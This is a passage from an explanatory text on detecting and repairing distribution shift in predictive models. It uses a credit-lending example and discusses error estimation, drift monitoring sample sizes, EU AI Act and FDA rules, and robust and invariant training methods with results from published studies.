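Of every 1,000 people in the lender's original test set of 10,000, the model left 840 unflagged. Their average score was 3.6%, so about 30 of them are expected to be mistakes. The 160 it flagged had an average score of 44%, so the other 56%, or about 90 people, are expected to be mistakes. The total is 120 in 1,000, or 12%, calculated without using any outcomes. When the freelancer campaign raises the self-employed share to 50%, the estimate correctly rises to 18%, provided the scores are calibrated within each group.

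The method fails when the probabilities are no longer accurate. After the accountants redefined default as 30 days behind, the true error rate was 14%, but the estimate would have stayed at 12% because the scores hadn't changed. The method can also fail for pensioners, since the model may give them very confident scores without evidence.

Another approach compares two models. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. So if e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, d is the share of cases on which they disagree, and b is the share on which both are wrong,

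$$e_1+e_2=d+2b$$

If two models disagree about 16% of new applicants, their average error rate must be at least 8%, whatever the new population is like. The average could be higher, because both models may be wrong about the same applicants. If both are wrong about another 10%, the average is 18%. Models trained on the same past loans are likely to share many mistakes, especially if those mistakes come from a change in how people repay.

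In 2022, Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting, rather than only a minimum. When the accuracies of many neural networks in an old and a new setting fall on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of those networks agree tend to fall on nearly the same line. A user can find that line from unlabelled cases and use it to estimate a network's new accuracy from its old one. The method is promising for images, where such lines are common, but less so for the lender's move abroad, because in the five moves between places that Liu and colleagues studied, a line explained at most half of the variation in accuracy.

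### Faulty records or different people?

A change in a recorded value can come from the people or from the software that records them. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records, it fills in zeros, so recorded activity also falls, but nobody has become more likely to leave.

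Importance weighting works well in the first case because it gives more weight to past subscribers who listened little. It is misleading in the second case because many of the zeros belong to keen listeners. Optimal transport, which here pairs new records with old ones and gives the new records the old ones' answers, works well in the second case and poorly in the first. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

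| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened at once, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues instead reproduce both changes on old cases with known answers. If age is missing from 60% of the new records, for example, they delete it from 60% of the old ones and fill the gaps the way the live software does. They then reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only fields that the fault hasn't affected, and count the model's mistakes. Repeating this with the fault repaired shows how many mistakes a repair would prevent.

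They tested the method on loans made between 2007 and 2018 by LendingClub, an American online lender. When they simulated gaps in the data, the accuracy estimate that assumed no change was wrong by 6.7 percentage points on average. Importance weighting was wrong by 1.8 points and the combined method by 1.5. When the simulated faults changed categories or units instead, the three figures were 8.6, 2.8 and 1.4. For F1 with gaps in the data, however, assuming no change did slightly better than the combined method.

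In a 12-week trial on the subscriber data, the method also showed that the most obvious fault is not always the most harmful. In week six, many records failed to match, but repairing them would have helped little, while correcting an altered list of payment types would have helped most. In week eight, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled from the week before. The cause is unknown, but a change in how similar people behave would have had this effect.

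The results are probably better than a company would get in practice, because the researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified in the method's input which ones had occurred. In a test with four faults at once, the estimates got worse when the input specified fewer of them.

The lender could test the effect of a change in its income field the same way. If the form now asks for net income instead of gross, the lender can convert the gross incomes on its 10,000 old test loans to net, run the model again, and compare the predictions with the actual outcomes. If the error rate rises from 12% to 15%, correcting the field should lower the error rate by about three percentage points for applicants like the old ones.

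### How many new outcomes does it take?

One of the lender's models was wrong for 5% of existing customers and 25% of new ones, or 7% overall. Its error rate could rise to 10% just because new customers went from 10% to 25% of applicants, which the lender can see immediately from the application forms. If the rate rose because people had started to repay differently, the lender would need repayment outcomes to find out.

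The number it needs depends on how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it will accept missing a real rise. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the rise, the usual approximation is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.07\times0.93}+0.84\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}}{0.10-0.07}\right)^2\approx500$$

Among 500 cases, the lender would expect 35 mistakes at the old rate and 50 at the new one, and it should investigate if it finds 45 or more. It would need about 720 cases to have a 90% chance of noticing the increase.

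This assumes the old 7% is known exactly. If the lender has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it needs about 1,070 cases in each. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. The lender would need about 4,200 cases to detect a rise from 7% to 8%. In a 2026 study of models that decline to answer when unsure, a monitor caught only 11.3% of small changes in P(Y|X). Checking every month also adds false alarms, just as testing many fields does.

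For the lender, the delay matters more than the number of loans needed. Suppose the rise affects all loans made from January onwards. A lender that makes 100 loans a month needs five months to make 500 and another 12 months to learn the outcomes of the last ones, so it gets its answer after 17 months. A lender that makes 10,000 loans a month reaches 500 within two days but still has to wait a year. By then it has made 120,000 loans, with about 3,600 more mistakes than at the old rate.

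Both examples assume that the lender approves everyone. If it rejected flagged applicants, it would have to lend to a small random share of them to count its false alarms, which would cause some extra defaults.

Early outcomes can shorten the wait, but they are easy to misread because a default can happen at any time, while most repayments are certain only at the end. Suppose that six months after the lender made 1,000 loans, 30 borrowers have defaulted, 20 have repaid early and 950 are still paying. The default rate among finished loans is 60%, but that is useless as a forecast for all 1,000. Leest and colleagues left out the most recent LendingClub loans because the data included only those that had ended early.

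A better comparison is between the new loans and older loans at the same age. If 3% of earlier borrowers had defaulted by month six and 5% of the new ones have, the lender has a warning six months sooner. It still can't be sure that the final rate will be higher, because borrowers who would have defaulted later anyway may be defaulting earlier.

### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act places its main technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties don't apply yet. Under an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

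The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* contains rough counterparts to both conditions. Training and test data must be "sufficiently representative" and have statistical properties suited to the people concerned. Under paragraph 4, they must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to be used. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which is much of what the lender's comparison table does. The article sets no numerical threshold for representativeness.

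Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state its accuracy. If the system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This rule doesn't cover fixed models, although they can also change the cases they receive, as in the radiotherapy example. Article 10 partly covers such models by requiring developers to look for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

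Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's legal duties if it changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a bank would take on these duties if it bought software to choose who receives advertisements and then used it to assess credit. The original provider must tell the bank about the software's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the software must not be turned into a high-risk system.

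The same shift follows a substantial modification of a system that is already high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines this as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It is less clear whether taking unchanged software to a new country counts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, warns that applying a system in a new context may bring new duties, and that the purpose of a general-purpose system can be hard to determine.

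The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already in use on the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender's model in use before December 2027 could therefore become much less accurate as borrowers change and remain exempt from these duties.

In the United States, the FDA can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical AI device, which lets the maker carry out those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The guidance is not binding, but the changes must stay within the device's intended use (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical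 Devices*, 2025).

Such a plan covers changes the maker makes to the device. If a hospital's patients change and the software doesn't, the maker has no modification to submit. The FDA published separate draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life, but hasn't finalized it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for fiscal 2027.

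## What can be done when a condition fails?

The right repair depends on what has changed. Some repairs can be done in an afternoon with a batch of new application forms, while others require a year of data on new loans.

| What has changed | Repair | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| How common defaults are (label shift) | Rescale the scores | The new default rate |
| The mix of familiar applicants (covariate shift with overlap) | Reweight the old loans and refit | New application forms |
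| A field or a definition | Convert the field or relabel the old loans | Someone who knows what changed |
| How people repay (concept shift) | Refit on new outcomes, or stop using the model | New loans and a year's wait |
| New kinds of applicant (no overlap) | Leave the decision to a person | A way to recognise them |

The lender has to be fairly sure which condition has failed, because a repair for one failure can do harm if the real problem is another. For example, rescaling the scores would make them wrong if defaults had become rarer only because the new applicants were richer.

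### Correcting for a new default rate

As Bayes' rule showed earlier, label shift changes an applicant's odds of default only through the overall odds. Let π be the old default rate, π′ the new one, p an applicant's old score and p′ the corrected score. The lender takes the applicant's old odds, divides them by the old overall odds and multiplies by the new ones:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

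Solving for p′ gives the prior correction:

$$p'=\frac{p\,\pi'/\pi}{p\,\pi'/\pi+(1-p)(1-\pi')/(1-\pi)}$$

If the default rate falls from 10% to 2%, a score of 50% becomes 0.10/(0.10 + 0.544), or about 16%. The lender doesn't have to retrain the model, but its old scores must have been well calibrated.

It also needs the new default rate before any new loan has run its course. The lender's improved model (whose figures are again invented) flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of repayers, and label shift leaves both rates alone. The share of applicants it flags therefore reveals the default rate. If it flags 11.4% of the new applicants,

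$$\pi'=\frac{0.114-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.02$$

This estimate requires many application forms. With 1,000 applicants, it has a margin of sampling error of nearly three percentage points, which is too wide to be useful when the rate is 2%. With 10,000, the margin is 0.9 points, and the corrected value of a 50% score is somewhere between 9% and 21%.

### Refit, or stop

If the only change is in the proportions of familiar kinds of applicants, the lender can refit the model with the importance weights described earlier, though this reduces the effective sample size. Reweighting helps most when the model is too simple to predict risk accurately for every kind of applicant. It will not improve a model that already predicts the true risk for each kind.

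Retraining a model for a new definition of default may not require new loans either. When the accountants redefined default as being 30 days behind, the lender's payment records already showed which past borrowers had been 30 days late, so the lender could relabel all 40,000 loans and retrain the model within the week.

If applicants who give the same information now repay differently, the outcomes of old loans no longer show how new applicants will repay, and the lender needs data from new loans. Until then, it has to decide whether using the old model is still better than using none. Suppose a missed default costs 4 and a wrongful refusal costs 1, and that of every 1,000 applicants the model now flags 40 who would default and 180 who would repay. Refusing them saves 160 and costs 180, so the lender would do better to approve everyone. In general, refusing the flagged applicants pays only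 if the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who would default, is above the cost threshold, and here it is 18% against a threshold of 20%.

### Declining to answer

A model can also leave some cases to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. A program's precision is the share of its answers that are right, and its coverage is the share of cases it answers. The researchers certify a threshold if a sample of labelled cases shows, with high statistical confidence, that precision is at least 90%.

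They tested what happens to the certificate after a shift, using requests to a digital assistant that has to work out what the user wants. In one test, they raised the share of requests that fit none of the assistant's categories to 30%. In another, they left the requests unchanged and turned some of the assistant's confident right answers into wrong ones.

| Change | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
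|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category | None | 75.3% | not given |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweighting with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweighting with estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Answers change, severity 5% | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Answers change, severity 10% | New labels | no certificate | 0% |

The first change is a label shift. Reweighting with exact weights restored the precision, but the program then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, it answered more but missed the 90% target. Reweighting did not help when only the right answers changed, because the new requests looked just like the old ones. Every weight was therefore 1, and the threshold did not change.

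New labels did reveal the second kind of change, but using them again reduced coverage by about half. At 10% severity, they could only show that the program should stop answering. This is roughly as expected, because if a tenth of the most confident answers are wrong, no confidence threshold will give a precision above 90%.

In the same study, a monitor that checked the true answers to 5% of requests caught only 11.3% of small changes (2.5% severity). It had 2,000 checks in which to raise an alarm, and the program would have handled about 40,000 requests in that time.

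Certifying groups separately also takes more data than one might expect. In another of their calculations with a 90% target, a single group with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of a certificate. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%.

A confidence threshold is unsuitable for pensioners because the lender's model may give them confident scores without any evidence. A rule that sends everyone over a certain age to a loan officer is safer. But the officer may also know little about lending to pensioners, and if the officer refuses them all, the lender will never have the data to do better. To get that data, the lender could approve a limited number of small loans to pensioners and record what happens.

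### Training for the worst case

The repairs so far require some knowledge of what has changed. A more ambitious aim is to train a model that will hold up without that knowledge. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training distribution, one minimises the worst average loss over a whole set 𝒬 of distributions that might turn up:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(Y,f_\theta(X))\big]$$

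This is distributionally robust optimisation, and the result depends heavily on the choice of 𝒬. Suppose 𝒬 contains every possible mix of salaried and self-employed applicants. One model misclassifies 8% of salaried applicants and 28% of self-employed applicants, and another misclassifies 13% and 18%. At present 80% of applicants are salaried, so the first model has the lower overall error rate, 12% against 14%. The robust method selects the second, because its error rate can't exceed 18% under any mix, while the first model's can reach 28%. The second has the lower error rate once more than a third of applicants are self-employed. But it may not remain the safer model if the self-employed start to repay differently, because 𝒬 contains only changes of mix.

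If 𝒬 instead contains every distribution that one could produce by changing the inputs by any amount, the best model uses only the causes of the answer, provided that the data include all of those causes and that they always produce the answer in the same way. Effects of the answer can also help predict it, but their relationship to it may change.

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), tries to get the same protection without a list of causes. It uses training data from several settings, e, and looks for a way Φ of summarising the inputs that lets one predictor, w, be the best in every setting at once:

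$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{where } w \text{ minimises } R_e(w'\circ\Phi) \text{ over } w' \text{ for every } e$$

The usual example is a picture whose shape determines the answer and whose colour is only correlated with it. If colour matches the answer 90% of the time in one setting and 80% in another, the best way to use colour differs between the two, so the method should learn to ignore it. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour matched the answer 98% of the time in training and 2% in the test. Accuracy fell to 14% with ordinary training but stayed near 85% for a model that used only shape.

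### How these methods did in tests

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of Arjovsky's co-authors, later compared invariant risk minimisation and similar methods on equal terms in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets, nine methods and three ways of choosing a method's settings, and found that ordinary training, carefully done, did as well as any of the other methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, which is hard to do without labelled cases from the new domain.

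*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed's definition of the task doesn't address networks already trained on other pictures. If those pictures resemble the test pictures, the test setting isn't new. For example, sketches aren't new to CLIP, because it has already trained on similar pictures. This overlap could make the test easier for all the methods and hide the differences between them.

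Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the causal idea more directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They took 16 prediction tasks that use tables of data about people, most of them from TableShift, and drew on medical and social research to sort the inputs by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking count as causes. Obesity is only arguably a cause, because insulin treatment can also add weight. High blood pressure counts as a consequence. They then trained standard models on each set of inputs and tested them on new places or groups.

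In all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models that used only the causes of the outcome, both in the original setting and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between the two settings. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting, though advocates of causal models would expect the opposite. Invariant risk minimisation and related methods generally did no better than standard models restricted to causes.

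In the two intensive-care tasks, the lists of causes held only five of 7,491 inputs, and a model with so little information will do badly anywhere. But Nastl and Hardt also tried longer lists that included everything arguably causal, 1,445 inputs in those two tasks, and models using these still did worse than models using every input. The results don't refute the theory, under which using only the causes gives the best worst-case performance if the table records every cause. They do suggest that real tables rarely satisfy the assumptions, and that the worst case rarely happens.

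Robust optimisation has a mixed record. Liu and colleagues found on similar data that the class of model and its tuning mattered more than the settings of the robust objective. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports better results with a newer method, designed to improve accuracy for the worst-off group. It adapts TabPFN, the model that learned from artificial tables, to data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. On average, the worst-off group's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.1% with one version and to 77.2% with another, while overall accuracy stayed near 80%. In Massachusetts, however, the first version lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by six points.

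### The wrong kind of shift?

Defenders of these methods reply that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. If the misleading cues in the training data still predict the outcome in the test data, a method that ignores them can only reduce its accuracy by doing so.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that lets one calculate how large a shift has to be. A quantity Y is the sum of two causes and random noise with variance 1. Two symptoms each equal Y plus separate noise of the same size. In the new setting, one symptom reads t units too high.

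| Inputs used | Average squared error in the new setting |
|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The last row is easy to check by hand, because the two symptoms and the sum of the causes are three independent estimates of Y. Each has an error variance of 1, so their average has an error variance of 1/3. If one estimate is too high by t, the average is too high by t/3, which adds t²/9 to the mean squared error.

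Using all the variables is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats using the causes alone until t is about 2.4. So even someone who knows exactly which symptom to drop should keep it until it is off by more than the typical size of its noise. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal models did better only after a strong shift.

The training data may not show which symptom is unstable. In one version of the example, the training data come from two settings that differ only in one of the causes, so both symptoms look equally reliable and invariant risk minimisation produces the same model as ordinary training. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a similar result for coloured digits. When colour was linked to the answer in the same way in all the training settings, methods failed badly in a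 setting where the link was reversed. Adding another training setting with the usual link didn't help much, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst result much closer to the typical one.

Robust methods perform much better than ordinary training in some tests. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains of 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, and 49.5 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which gender is the misleading clue. The gain on coloured digits was 6.6 points.

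The defenders are therefore right that the result depends on the shift. But researchers built the coloured digits and Waterbirds to contain a cue that would fail, and a lender has to ask whether its own data contain one. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to proponents of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods succeed, which seems fair. When a lender knows that a cue will fail, it can often do something simpler, such as ignore the older missed payments on a foreign credit file and keep the rest.

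### What a few new labels can do

If the lender has new cases with known answers, it can try several models on them and see which works. Kostin and colleagues show that if the errors of two candidate models differ by Δ, the lender needs on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases to get the benefit of the better one, and no method can do so reliably with far fewer. A large shift makes the models' errors very different, so a handful of cases is enough. In simulations of the example above, eight labelled cases worked much better than four when the shift was medium-sized. If the models are nearly equally good, the lender needs many cases to identify the better one, but choosing the worse one adds little error.

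The analysis covers linear models that predict a number. Default is a yes-or-no outcome and depends partly on chance, so a lender would probably need more cases than the simulations suggest.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tried adapting models with a few labelled cases. They tested this on 7,650 moves of a model from one American state to another, 2,550 for each of three census tasks. They wrote each person's record as sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used a language model to turn the text into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small neural network then learned to predict the answer from those numbers. They hoped the language model's knowledge of the world would make up for facts missing from the table.

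The table below gives the share of moves in which the language-model method came first, counting only moves in which the best method led the runner-up by more than one point.

| Task | No adaptation | After training on 32 people from the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Residential mobility | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

For insurance, the 32 labels raised the F1 score by an average of 1.2 points over all moves, but by 5.4 points over the 500 moves where P(Y|X) had changed most. Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy improved predictions for insurance but worsened them for mobility, so added context helps only if it is relevant to the task.

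The method needs more than 32 labels. Zeng and colleagues used another 32 people from the new state, split evenly between the two answers, to choose the model's settings, even for the results without adaptation. To find 16 defaulters, a lender with a 10% default rate would need the outcomes of about 160 loans, and one with a 2% rate would need about 800. That is still far fewer than the 40,000 loans used to build the original model, but the lender would still have to wait 12 months for the outcomes.

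### Models trained to expect drift

Another approach is to train a model on many examples of change so that it can predict the next one. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of TabPFN trained on millions of artificial tables in which the links between causes and effects shift over time. Given a real table with dates, the model should detect a trend and extend it into the future.

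Averaged over 18 test datasets, the model's accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Most of the gain came from the eight artificial datasets, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4%. On the ten real datasets, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.6%, and the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.820 to 0.822. The model's probabilities were also better calibrated, which may matter more to a lender than the extra accuracy.

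Later tests have been less encouraging. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran the drift-trained model on 14 datasets and report an average change of −1.4 percentage points on shifted data, and −2.2 points on the datasets where the shift was harmful. The model did measurably worse on three datasets. All three consist of images, though, and a model that learned to follow gradual trends had no particular reason to do well on them.

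In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent TabPFN-type models, none specially trained to handle drift, on three TableShift tasks. They report that AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 after the shift, although a few models did slightly better. Models pretrained on real tables scored higher, but their losses were no smaller.

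One of the three tasks was home-equity credit, on which TableShift's tree-based models had lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The newer models lost a comparatively moderate amount of AUROC. Since AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold, much of the earlier loss may have come from scores that no longer fitted the new default rate. If so, correcting the scores for that rate could recover part of the loss without a new method.

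Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an alarm should come before any automatic adaptation. Their alarm briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on some old cases with known answers while contradicting its earlier predictions on a batch of new cases. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict and the error on the old cases stays high. If the new cases are very different, the model can meet both goals, so an unusually low error on the old cases triggers the alarm.

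In their tests, the alarm matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and was less easily set off by harmless shifts. Their proof that the alarm works covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten benchmarks they checked met the proof's condition. The alarm also doesn't use new outcomes, so it would miss a change like the cut in overtime.
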